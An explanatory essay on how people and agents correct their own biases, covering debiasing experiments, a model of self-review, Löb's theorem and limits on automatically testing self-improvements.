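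Thorstad proposes to excuse only the limits of a person's cognitive architecture, the features of a mind that stay the same over time and across tasks, such as working memory capacity. A man with a poor working memory can still form a realistic opinion of his driving, so his memory does not excuse his overconfidence. Thorstad does not claim that the line between architectural limits and other limits is perfectly sharp. Habits are a difficult case because a person may be unable to drop one today but able to change it with practice.

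Some biases are errors even when we account for the effort that thinking takes. The people who looked for patterns in Simon's random sequence of X's and O's could have been right more often with less thought, so saving effort cannot justify their search for patterns.

Other biases are errors because the stakes are high and the remedy is easy. A doctor who greatly overestimates the chance that a woman with a positive test is ill would treat many healthy women, yet most of the gynaecologists in Gigerenzer's study learned to avoid this mistake in a single training session. A doctor who has never come across the right method may have an excuse today, but if she reads such tests every week, she has good reason to learn it.

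It is harder to say whether the wheel of fortune experiment shows a mistake. Lieder argues that it is usually sensible to treat a number in someone's question as a clue, because people tend to ask about values that are roughly right. The habit may be a good one, but the participants had just watched the wheel produce the number, and they could have started from a rough guess of their own just as quickly.

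## What correcting oneself requires, and what an agent cannot prove about itself

Recognizing that a bias is a mistake does not remove it. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what a person needs in order to correct a biased judgment. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, restate their conditions. She must:

- know that a bias has affected her judgment
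- want to correct it
- know its direction and size
- have enough control over her response to make the correction.

*Mental Contamination and the Debiasing Problem* (Wilson, Centerbar and Brekke, 2002) gives the example of Ms. Green, a law firm partner who interviews a young African-American lawyer named Mr. Jones. She immediately finds him arrogant and not very brilliant, and argues against hiring him. Later she wonders whether his race influenced her. She wants to be fair (the second condition) and could still change her vote (the fourth). But people notice their impressions without noticing how they formed them, so she can't tell whether she was biased or by how much. If she raises her rating of Mr. Jones, she may correct too little, or so much that she prefers him to a better candidate.

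### When a condition is missing

Wilson and his colleagues tested whether motivation is enough. They asked 58 students to estimate how many physicians the local phone book listed. Some students first compared that number with an arbitrary one. Half the students could win dinner for two by giving the most accurate estimate, while the others could win it on a different question. The arbitrary number raised estimates, and the prize did not detectably change this effect. The sample may have been too small to reveal a slight improvement, but the result fits Simmons's later finding that motivation helps people who know which way to adjust.

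In a second experiment, with 408 students, the researchers explained the bias and asked people to avoid it. Students who saw no arbitrary number estimated 219 physicians on average. The researchers told three other groups, before they compared the numbers, that a large number in their heads would raise their estimates, but these groups still averaged between 487 and 539. They wrongly told another group that a large number would lower their estimates, and that group averaged 641. The students seem to have adjusted in whichever direction the warning suggested, though some may have been trying to please the experimenters. Even those who knew the right direction did not know how far to adjust.

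People can also adjust too far. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993), in *Awareness of the influence as a determinant of assimilation versus contrast*, had 81 students listen to words that suggested either helpfulness or dishonesty, supposedly as part of a hearing task. The students then heard about Thomas, a research assistant who gives exam questions to a friend in danger of failing. Before the story, half of them answered questions that reminded them of the earlier words. They rated how likeable Thomas was on a nine-point scale:

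| | After positive words | After negative words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not reminded | 6.10 | 4.95 | +1.15 |
| Reminded | 5.60 | 6.95 | −1.35 |

The reminder reversed the words' influence but did not reduce it. An adjustment improves an estimate only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the bias. If an estimate is 20 units too high, subtracting 30 improves it, because it is then only 10 too low, but subtracting 50 makes it worse, at 30 too low.

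The experiment is weak evidence that overcorrection is common. Each group had only about 20 students, the researchers had not predicted the reversal, and it did not appear when students described Thomas in their own words. In a passage that Econlib (2010) quotes, Wilson and Brekke reported that making people aware of a bias had removed it in some earlier studies, while in others people had corrected too little, too much or not at all.

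Strack and colleagues distinguish between adjusting a judgment and working it out again from other information. Adjusting it requires knowing the direction and strength of the bias, while working it out again does not, provided the bias has not affected the other information. The doctor who thinks that a positive test means an 85% chance of cancer can apply Bayes' rule and get 9.2%, without asking whether 85% is too high. Ms. Green has no formula for her impression of Mr. Jones, but she could ask every candidate for written work and grade it without seeing the names.

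### Repairs and damage

A person who reviews her answers may turn wrong ones right, but she may also turn right ones wrong. The following model of this trade-off is this reference's own illustration. Suppose a share *a* of her answers are right. The repair rate *p* is the chance that a review turns a wrong answer right, and the damage rate *q* is the chance that it turns a right answer wrong. After one review, her accuracy is

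$$a' = a(1-q) + (1-a)p$$

The review helps only if it repairs more answers than it damages, that is, if $(1-a)p > aq$. Suppose *p* is 0.25 and *q* is 0.08. If she starts with 60 right answers out of 100, a review repairs 10 of the 40 wrong ones and damages about 5 of the right ones. If she starts with 80 right, it repairs 5 and damages about 6.

To find where repeated reviews lead, we can look for the accuracy at which repairs and damage balance. Setting $(1-a)p = aq$ gives

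$$a^* = \frac{p}{p+q}$$

With these rates the balance is at 0.25/0.33, or about 76%. Each review multiplies the distance from this point by 1 − *p* − *q*, which is 0.67, so her accuracy approaches 76% from either side:

| Number of reviews | Starting at 80% | Starting at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 77.7% | 68.7% |
| 5 | 76.3% | 73.6% |
| 10 | 75.8% | 75.5% |

A more accurate agent needs a more selective review. A review improves accuracy *a* only if the ratio of the repair rate *p* to the damage rate *q* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). At 60% accuracy, the repair rate must be more than 1.5 times the damage rate. At 80% it must be more than 4 times as high, and at 99% more than 99 times. A review that would help a beginner can therefore make an expert less accurate, even if the expert reviews just as carefully.

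The model assumes that the rates stay the same from one review to the next, which is often unrealistic. Early reviews tend to catch the easiest mistakes, leaving the hard ones. Suppose half of her wrong answers are slips, of which she repairs half in each review, and the other half come from a misunderstanding that she will never find by reviewing. The repair rate in the first review is still 0.25. But if she starts at 60% and every damaged answer becomes a slip, her accuracy now approaches 69% instead of 76%.

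Misunderstandings like this are hard to correct because the same fault affects both the answer and the check. A doctor who ignores the base rate will probably ignore it again when he rechecks, get 85% a second time, and become more confident. Checking his multiplication would not help, because he may have multiplied the wrong numbers correctly.

Wilson and colleagues found something similar in the experiment with warnings. Students who had seen the arbitrary number but reported that it had no effect on them still estimated 365 physicians on average, compared with 219 among students who hadn't seen it. The first group was selected by what its members reported, so the groups weren't randomly chosen. Still, the result suggests that many students in the first group looked for the bias in their own thinking and failed to find it.

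### Can reflection be trusted to check itself?

The philosopher Hilary Kornblith thinks that this problem affects reflection in general. By reflection he means stopping to ask whether one should hold a belief or perform an action. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People reflect because they may have formed their beliefs in unreliable ways.
2. Reflection produces further beliefs, for example about why they hold a belief and whether those reasons are good.
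3. People form these further beliefs by psychological processes that can also be unreliable.
4. So reflection cannot guarantee the reliability that the first beliefs lacked.

Requiring every belief to pass a further check does not help either, because the result of that check is also a belief and would need a check of its own, and so on without end.

Kornblith supports the third premise with psychological research. Ambardekar (2024), in *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection*, describes a 1977 study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people judged the quality of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the ones at the right-hand end four times as often as those at the left, but explained their choices by the knit or the workmanship. If they had reflected on whether these reasons were good, they would have been assessing reasons that had little to do with their choices.

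Ambardekar replies that people can reflect without knowing why they hold a belief. A juror can ask whether the evidence supports a guilty verdict, which is a question about the evidence, not her own mind. The doctor can correct his 85% estimate by learning how base rates matter, even if he never finds out why he ignored them. Ambardekar accepts that reflection must also lead people to change their minds for the better. But he argues that Kornblith's evidence on this point concerns people reflecting alone, and that reflecting with others may work better. In the model, a colleague has a higher repair rate if her mistakes differ from the doctor's.

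Another reply is that correction does not require a guarantee. The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must repair their ship at sea. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but not all of them at once. Similarly, a person can use some of her beliefs to test another, and later test the ones she relied on, without any of them being infallible. The reviewer in the model misses three quarters of the mistakes and makes some right answers wrong, but still raises accuracy from 60% to 65%.

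This reply works only if a person's beliefs do not all share the same fault. If she misreads every document in the same way, comparing one with another will not reveal the error. Kornblith also accepts that reflection is sometimes useful. He argues in *Don't Think Twice, It's Alright* (2019) that philosophers and ordinary people have vastly overestimated its value, and that claim is compatible with piecemeal correction. How often reflection repairs beliefs and how often it damages them are empirical questions that philosophical argument cannot settle.

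### Proving one's own reasoning sound

Two theorems of mathematical logic limit how far an agent can replace fallible checks on its own reasoning with a proof that the reasoning never goes wrong. Let T be a consistent theory that includes ordinary (Peano) arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Because numbers can encode sentences and proofs, arithmetic can express claims about what T proves. The notation $\Box S$ stands for the arithmetical sentence that expresses "T proves S" under a standard encoding.

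**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem** (Kurt Gödel, 1931): T does not prove $\neg\Box(0=1)$, the sentence that expresses T's own consistency.

**Löb's theorem** (Martin Löb, 1955): for any sentence S, if T proves $\Box S \rightarrow S$, then T proves S.

The sentence $\Box S \rightarrow S$ means "if T proves S, then S is true". Anyone who trusts T will accept it for every S, but by Löb's theorem, T proves it only when T already proves S.

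The proof uses three facts about $\Box$:

- If T proves A, then T proves $\Box A$.
- T proves $\Box(A \rightarrow B) \rightarrow (\Box A \rightarrow \Box B)$.
- T proves $\Box A \rightarrow \Box\Box A$.

Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences also gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to $\Box L \rightarrow S$. L means "if T proves this sentence, then S". Suppose that T proves $\Box S \rightarrow S$.

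1. T proves $L \rightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow S)$, so by the first two facts it proves $\Box L \rightarrow (\Box\Box L \rightarrow \Box S)$.
2. By the third fact, T proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\Box L$, so it also proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box S$.
3. Since T proves $\Box S \rightarrow S$, it proves $\Box L \rightarrow S$.
4. This is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By the first fact, T then proves $\Box L$.
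5. From $\Box L$ and $\Box L \rightarrow S$, T proves S.

Gödel's theorem follows if S is "0 = 1". T can refute 0 = 1, so in T the consistency sentence is equivalent to $\Box(0=1) \rightarrow 0=1$. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

If an agent accepts a mathematical claim only when it has a proof in T, and T cannot prove Goldbach's conjecture, then the agent cannot prove the statement "if T proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true." The same problem arises if the agent wants to hand its decisions to a successor that also reasons in T. The agent would like to prove that any act the successor proves safe is safe. It can do this only for acts it could already prove safe itself, but it wanted a successor partly to handle the others. Researchers on self-modifying AI call this the Löbian obstacle.

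The agent could adopt a stronger theory by adding to T the axiom that T is consistent. The stronger theory proves that T is consistent, but it cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The theorems are less worrying than they seem, because a proof in T of T's own consistency would have been no reason to trust T. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency. The theorems also don't rule out confidence without proof. The logical inductor designed by Garrabrant and colleagues revises its credences as proofs appear, and over time it becomes nearly certain that arithmetic has no short proof of a contradiction. On day *n*, "short" can mean as many as 2<sup>*n*</sup> characters.

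The two theorems also don't apply directly to most biases. Ms. Green doesn't need to prove that arithmetic is consistent to find out whether she treated Mr. Jones fairly.

### No perfect test of improvements

An agent could test each proposed change to itself and adopt only the improvements, instead of proving that all its reasoning is sound. In the preprint *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) ask whether an automatic gate could do this. Their agent is a program *p*, and a proposed replacement is another program *q*. The gate *V* is a program that reads both, always stops, and either accepts or rejects the change.

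In this simple example, a program scores 1 if it stops and prints 1 when its input is 0, and scores 0 otherwise. A replacement is an improvement if it scores higher than the program it replaces. A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement.

**Theorem.** No gate that always stops is both sound and complete.

The proof constructs a replacement that does the opposite of what the gate expects. By a result known as Kleene's recursion theorem, a programmer can write a program that uses its own complete text. Let *p* be a program that always prints 0, so its score is 0. Let *q* be a program that does the following on input 0:

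1. It runs *V* on *p* and *q*.
2. It prints 0 if *V* accepts the change, and 1 if *V* rejects it.

Since *V* always stops, *q* does too. If *V* accepts the change, *q* prints 0, so it is no improvement and *V* is unsound. If *V* rejects it, *q* prints 1, so *V* has rejected an improvement and is incomplete.

The argument resembles the one for the halting problem, and the theorem is close to Rice's theorem, published in 1953. Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once *p* is fixed, "has a higher score than *p*" is a property of this kind, so a sound and complete gate would contradict Rice's theorem. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no new mathematical technique. Their proof adds an explicit example of a replacement that is good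 if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it.

They also consider an easier task, in which a program only has to find one improvement in a list if the list contains any. Even if the program can read the code that generates the list, it fails in some cases. Suppose the first item is a replacement that prints 0 if the search program selects it and 1 otherwise, and every other item is the old agent. If the search program selects the first item, it has not found an improvement. If it selects anything else, or nothing, it has missed the only improvement.

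Letting the gate flip coins does not help if it must be right at least two thirds of the time in every case. Another program could check every possible sequence of coin flips and give the more likely verdict, and that program would be a perfect gate. Keeping the gate's code secret may stop someone from writing the replacement that defeats it, but such a replacement still exists.

Complete self-knowledge does not remove the difficulty either. People cannot observe how they form many of their impressions, but a program can contain a complete description of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, construct a program that simulates its own code, but also conclude that no general method can decide what counts as an improvement. The program *q*, too, uses its complete text to defeat the gate.

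### What a limited test can miss

Either requirement is easy to satisfy alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful gate accepts a change only if given a proof that the change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine, in 2003. If its proof system is sound, it never accepts a change for the worse, but Moser and colleagues point out that it must miss infinitely many improvements. Proving that *q* has a higher score than *p* includes proving that *p* never prints 1, and no sound proof system can prove every true claim of this kind. By Löb's theorem, if the machine cannot prove that a change is an improvement, it also cannot prove in the same system that a proof of this would be correct.

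Another way to avoid the problem is to limit the test. Suppose a gate considers at most 100 replacements, limits the time spent generating each one, and gives each replacement one second to print 1. It can then test them all, and will find an improvement in the timed score if any of them offers one. The replacement that defeated the unlimited gate no longer works. To decide what to print, it would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than one second, so it would run out of time and score 0.

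The limits make a perfect test possible, but only of what happens within one second. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes, each of which raises the timed score but lowers the true score. In a small version, an agent starts out solving ten tasks correctly, but too slowly to earn any timed score. Each change makes it fast enough on one task but wrong on another.

| Changes accepted | Right and in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
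|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every change because each raises the timed score, yet after five changes the agent solves half as many tasks as before. In the terms of the earlier model, the gate measures repairs but not damage. The example involves no self-reference and no attempt to deceive the gate.

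Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss if the limit were long enough. The example proves that such drift is possible, but not that it is common.

### Partial self-correction

These theorems rule out a test that is right about every possible change, and a proof in T that T's proofs can always be trusted, but they don't set the repair rate at zero. An agent can still prove that many particular changes are improvements. For example, an agent that finds common factors of large numbers by trying every possible divisor can prove that Euclid's method gives the same answers much faster. It can then switch methods safely, even though it can't judge every other program it might adopt.

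For most human judgments there is no such proof, but a person can measure how well her reviews work if she eventually learns the right answers. Suppose a doctor rereads 200 old cases whose outcomes she has not yet looked up, and her first diagnosis was right in 150 of them. If rereading leads her to correct 12 of the 50 wrong diagnoses and replace 12 of the 150 right ones with wrong ones, her repair rate is 24% and her damage rate is 8%. Her accuracy stays at 75%, so she has no reason to reread every case. These rates are estimates and may not apply to new kinds of cases.

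An agent may do better by choosing which answers to review. The agent in the earlier example is right 80% of the time, and when she reviews her answers she repairs 25% of the wrong ones and damages 8% of the right ones. Reviewing everything therefore lowers her accuracy to 78.6%. But suppose she feels sure of 60 answers out of 100, of which 57 are right, and doubts the other 40, of which 23 are right. If she reviews only the doubtful ones, and the rates are the same for them, she repairs about 4 answers and damages about 2, which raises her accuracy to 82.4%. This gain depends on her doubting wrong answers more often than right ones. If she reviewed 40 answers at random, her accuracy would fall to 79.4%.

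## How well people correct their own biases

People have to know which of their judgments to doubt before they can choose which to review, but they tend to suspect bias in others more than in themselves. Doctors, for example, think that gifts from drug companies strongly affect their colleagues' judgment but not their own. Psychologists call this tendency the bias blind spot.

### Seeing bias in other people

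Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, gave 24 Stanford students short descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 on average and the average American's at 6.75. These students might really have been less biased than the average American, so the researchers asked 30 others to compare themselves with their classmates, because the members of a class cannot, on average, be less biased than their average classmate. The second group still rated themselves as less susceptible, at 5.05 against 5.85, though this smaller gap was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases.

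The second group did not rate themselves better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, fear of public speaking or underestimating how long a task will take. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people eventually notice these failings but rarely notice the other biases in themselves. In a survey of 76 airport travellers, however, the biases that are hard to notice also tended to be the more embarrassing ones, so the researchers could not fully tell whether people underestimate these biases in themselves because they don't notice them or because they want to think well of themselves.

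The researchers also tested whether people would admit to a bias they had just shown. Of 91 students who compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as dependability and selfishness, 79 rated themselves better than average overall. The researchers then told the students that 70–80% of people do this, and asked how an objective measure would rate them. Only 19 of the 79 (24%) said they had been too generous to themselves, and 13% said they had been too modest.

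Some of these students were right, but if the 91 were typical of Stanford, only about 45 could be in the better half. So at least 34 of the 79 had overrated themselves, and at least 15 of those 34 did not admit it.

The original samples were small, but the main result has held up. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, repeated two of the experiments with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, after registering their plans in advance. They found a blind spot with an effect size of *d* = 1.00 (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33). This measure is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Unlike the Stanford students, these participants also claimed to have fewer ordinary shortcomings, such as procrastination,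 than other people, though this effect was smaller (*d* = 0.34). Some of the blind spot is therefore probably self-flattery.

Another part seems to come from how people look for bias. According to Pronin's *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2007), people rely heavily on introspection to assess their own bias, although bias tends to operate unconsciously. Someone who searches her thoughts for prejudice and finds none concludes that she is fair, but she judges whether other people are biased by what they do.

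Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested this explanation in 2007. Observers who could read another person's introspections still thought that person was more biased than they were. Participants stopped claiming to be less biased than their peers only after reading about how unconscious processes shape judgment. So people can learn not to rely on introspection, but they can't work out which of their judgments to change just from knowing that they are as biased as anyone else.

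Intelligence does not seem to help with detection either. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich compared people's cognitive ability with their blind spots for well-known reasoning errors. More able people did not have smaller blind spots, and some had slightly larger ones. Chandrashekar and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, as a failure to find an association. West and his colleagues also found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. An able person may know that she does better than others on most mental tasks and wrongly assume that she is also better at avoiding bias.

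### Trying to be fair

Someone who suspects she is biased can try harder to be objective. Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested whether this helps in a 1984 experiment with supporters and opponents of the death penalty. Each participant read about two studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Participants who received no further instructions thought the study supporting their own view was better conducted, and they became more convinced of that view.

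The researchers told another group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, but this made no detectable difference. They told a third group to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if exactly the same methods had produced the opposite result. This group's ratings no longer favored their own side. All three groups may have wanted to be fair, but in this experiment the first two didn't know how, and a one-sentence instruction was enough to teach the third.

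This method, called considering the opposite, also reduces some other biases. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a price that was too high or too low. The suggested price affected their valuations less if they first gave reasons why it might be wrong. As with working a judgment out again, people can use this method without knowing how large their bias is.

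The method can backfire if it is too demanding. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker found in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been predictable. They seem to have taken the difficulty of finding ten alternatives as a sign that there were few.

In all these experiments, the researchers also decided when people should consider the opposite. Outside the laboratory, people have to remember to do it themselves, and they are least likely to do so when their first judgment seems obviously right.

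### Training by game and video

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff proposed four steps for training people to avoid a bias: warn them about it, explain which way it pushes their judgments, give them feedback, and add extended coaching. For *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues built all four into computer games that took about an hour. They compared the games with half-hour videos that explained the biases and suggested remedies but gave no feedback or practice.

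The first game covers three biases: the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes), and the habit of explaining people's behavior by their character instead of their situation. The player searches for a missing neighbor and makes decisions designed to reveal these biases. At the end of each level, experts explain the biases, and the player sees how biased her decisions were and tries practice problems. The researchers randomly assigned 160 people to play this game and 83 to watch a video on the same biases. In a second experiment, 156 people played a different game and 82 watched a different video, both about anchoring, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as one does.

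Everyone took a test before the training, another immediately afterwards, and a third online 8 or 12 weeks later. About four fifths completed the last one. Compared with the first test, bias scores fell by these amounts:

| | Game, immediately | Game, later | Video, immediately | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment (12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

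A lasting reduction of a fifth to a third is large for an hour or less of training. But every participant received some training, so the random assignment can show only that the games worked better than the videos. The drop in bias since the first test may partly come from practice with this kind of question, or from participants knowing what the researchers wanted.

The effect sizes in the paper also look larger than they would in an ordinary comparison of two groups. For the game in the first experiment, *d* was 1.68 immediately and 1.11 after eight weeks. Where Morewedge and colleagues report enough detail to check, they divided the average change by the standard deviation of people's changes. This gives a larger figure than the usual method when people's before and after scores are closely correlated.

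The comparison between game and video still helps show how knowing about biases differs from controlling them. In the first experiment, people who watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognizing biases and telling them apart, and those who played the game scored 59. Yet the players' own judgments became less biased. They had practised avoiding the biases and had seen their mistakes, while the viewers had mostly learned what the biases were called and how they worked.

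The training also helped with problems it had not covered. The first game taught three of the six forms of confirmation bias that the researchers tested. Players improved about equally on the taught and untaught forms at first, but eight weeks later their improvement since the first test was larger on the untaught forms (*d* = 0.65 against 0.24). This suggests they had learned more than the answers to particular puzzles, although they still knew they were taking a test.

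### A test without a warning

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the first game helps when nothing reminds people of it. The participants were business students in Paris, whose school offered the game as free training in managerial decision-making. The students also had to analyse a business case as part of a regular course. Nobody told them that the case was connected to the game, and different staff ran the two sessions.

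In the case, each student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race with an engine that sometimes fails. Withdrawing means a large and certain loss. A graph of the temperatures at which the engine failed shows no clear pattern by itself. A second graph shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Students must compare the two to see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold weather on race day. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

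Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained students' rate. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* originally reported a 29% reduction and now reports 19%. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 26 points.

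The researchers did not assign students at random or register their analysis in advance. The students chose their own training dates, so more careful students might have signed up earlier. Trained students scored slightly higher on a short test of whether people check their first answers, but the difference in the case remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students who played the game within a day before or after the case, though that group is very small.

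Trained students wrote down fewer arguments for racing (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07) but not significantly more arguments against it. They may have become less eager to argue for their first idea without getting much better at looking for evidence against it. Sellier and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have thought of these arguments after deciding.

In *Rewiring decision making*, an article for PsyPost, the researchers wrote that the results address the worry that training makes people overcorrect or abandon useful shortcuts. A single case cannot settle this. Withdrawing was the right decision for every student, so the experiment could detect improvements from training but not harm. If the training had only made people reluctant to act on their first idea, it would have produced the same result here and worse decisions in a case where racing was right. The researchers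 found that a loss of confidence did not explain the effect, but a second case with the opposite answer would be a better test.

Even after training, most students got the case wrong. They probably didn't notice that their training applied, because the case included no cue to use it.

### What the larger reviews find

A systematic review, *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, counts an effect as lasting only if researchers measure it at least two weeks after the training. It counts an improvement as transfer only if it appears in real behavior, on a different kind of problem from the ones used in training. The business case comes close to this standard, but few other experiments do. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* notes that researchers have concentrated on immediate changes and rarely assessed long-term effects.

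The best recent evidence is a 2025 meta-analysis of 54 randomized experiments that tested ways of teaching almost 11,000 students to resist cognitive biases. In their own account, *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the researchers describe the benefits as modest, even where the teaching worked. The University of Queensland's press release, *Change my mind* (2025), made the stronger claim that erroneous thinking "can be reversed with training". Games worked better than lectures, and teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one at a time. Students benefited most when they made decisions themselves and immediately saw where they had gone wrong.

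In the meta-analysis, overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, but confirmation bias proved "almost impossible to budge". The detective game, by contrast, seemed to reduce confirmation bias both in the laboratory and in the business case. The meta-analysis deserves more weight because it includes only randomized trials and does not depend on one game. The game's laboratory results compared people with their own earlier scores, and its business-case results compared students who had chosen when to train. The game may still be better than most training, but researchers would need to repeat the business-case experiment with random assignment to find out.

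Reviews that count successes can give a more favorable impression of debiasing. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* covers 87 studies and classes 60 of the interventions as at least partly successful. A partial success may be a small improvement on one of several measures, so the count is a poor guide to how much patients or doctors would benefit.

Bias training has modest results, but they are better than those of exercises meant to strengthen thinking in general, such as memory games. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, conclude from a series of meta-analyses that such exercises have no effect on tasks unlike the ones people practise. Bias training instead teaches particular rules, such as looking for evidence against a hypothesis. A rule can help with any problem it fits, if the person recognizes that it fits. According to Morewedge and colleagues, several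 studies have found that people fail to apply their training to unfamiliar subjects because they don't recognize the underlying structure of the problem.

### Forecasts with scores

Forecasters have an advantage over most people who try to correct a bias, because they eventually find out whether they were right. From 2011 to 2015 the American intelligence agencies ran a tournament in which teams predicted political and economic events, such as whether a country would leave the euro by a certain date. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and their colleagues recruited more than 2,000 volunteers and randomly assigned them to different conditions. In 2014 they reported that a short course in probability and working in teams each made people more accurate. The course taught people, for example, to start with how often similar events had happened and to average different estimates.

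Welton Chang and colleagues later analyzed all four years and found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6–11% compared with no training. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The score shows a forecaster what overconfidence does to her accuracy. Suppose she says "90%" about a series of events, of which only 70% happen. Her average score is

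$$0.7 \times (1-0.9)^2 + 0.3 \times (0-0.9)^2 = 0.25$$

She would get the same score by saying "50%" every time, so her overconfidence has cancelled out everything she knows. If she said "70%" instead, her score would be 0.21. In general, if she says *p* and the events happen with frequency *f*, her average score is

$$(p-f)^2 + f(1-f)$$

The first term penalizes forecasts that are systematically too high or too low, and she can remove it by changing her numbers. The second depends on how uncertain the events remain given what she knows, and only better information or analysis can reduce it. For her, an improvement of 6–11% would be equivalent to lowering her forecasts from 90% to between 86% and 81%.

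She can see the direction and size of her bias from her record, which she could not do by introspection. She can then lower her next forecast without working out why she is overconfident. Forecasters also had a reason to try, because the tournament ranked them against each other. The random assignment shows that the course itself helped, but the volunteers took it in unusually favorable conditions, with clear questions, regular scores and an interest in being right.

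People get much worse feedback on most decisions. A manager who rejects a job applicant seldom learns how well that person would have done, and someone who chooses a career may wait decades to find out whether it was a good choice. Skill gained from feedback also tends not to carry over to other kinds of judgment. Morewedge and colleagues cite studies in which weather forecasters gave accurate probabilities of rain but were overconfident about their answers to general knowledge questions.

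### Rules, checklists and critics

Some aids work even if the people using them never notice their bias. The simplest is to describe the problem better. Replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.25 gallons over 100 miles, while replacing one that does 34 with one that does 50 saves about 0.9. Many people think the second change saves more. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people compare cars more accurately when they see gallons per 100 miles, because they no longer have to convert anything.

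Statistical rules go further and replace human judgment. Simple formulas have been more accurate than trained professionals at tasks such as deciding on parole and interpreting psychological tests. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did about as well as the formulas in many of the studies, but substantially better in only a few.

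Getting experts to follow the rule is difficult. In the 1960s the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied a formula for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis, which adds three scores from a personality test and subtracts two others. It was right about 70% of the time, while 29 clinicians averaged 62% and the best reached 67%. When clinicians could see the formula's answer and use it as they liked, they improved but still did worse than the formula. They overruled it too often when it was right, so they introduced more errors than they corrected.

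People overrule formulas partly because they are unwilling to rely on them. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people lose faith in a formula after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have also seen that it makes fewer than they do. In later experiments, people were more willing to use an imperfect formula if they could adjust its answers slightly. Keeping the adjustments small also limits how much worse they can make the answers.

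Checklists help with a different kind of mistake, in which people know a step but forget it because their attention is limited. In 2009 researchers reported that the death rate after surgery at eight hospitals around the world fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced a safety checklist. When 101 hospitals in Ontario introduced similar checklists, the rate fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. Neither study assigned hospitals at random, and staff can tick boxes without doing the steps. A checklist is also unlikely to catch a bias that affects how a person fills it in. For example, a doctor who has settled on a diagnosis can honestly tick "considered alternatives" after a few seconds' thought.

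Critics can find mistakes that nobody listed beforehand. David Moshman and Molly Geil tested this in 1998 with a puzzle about four cards. In a typical version, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides read E, K, 4 and 7. People must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. Most choose the E alone or the E and the 4. The correct answer is the E and the 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. In the study, 9% of people working alone got it right, compared with 75% of small groups. Most groups probably began with few or no members who knew the answer, so discussion must have done more than average their opinions.

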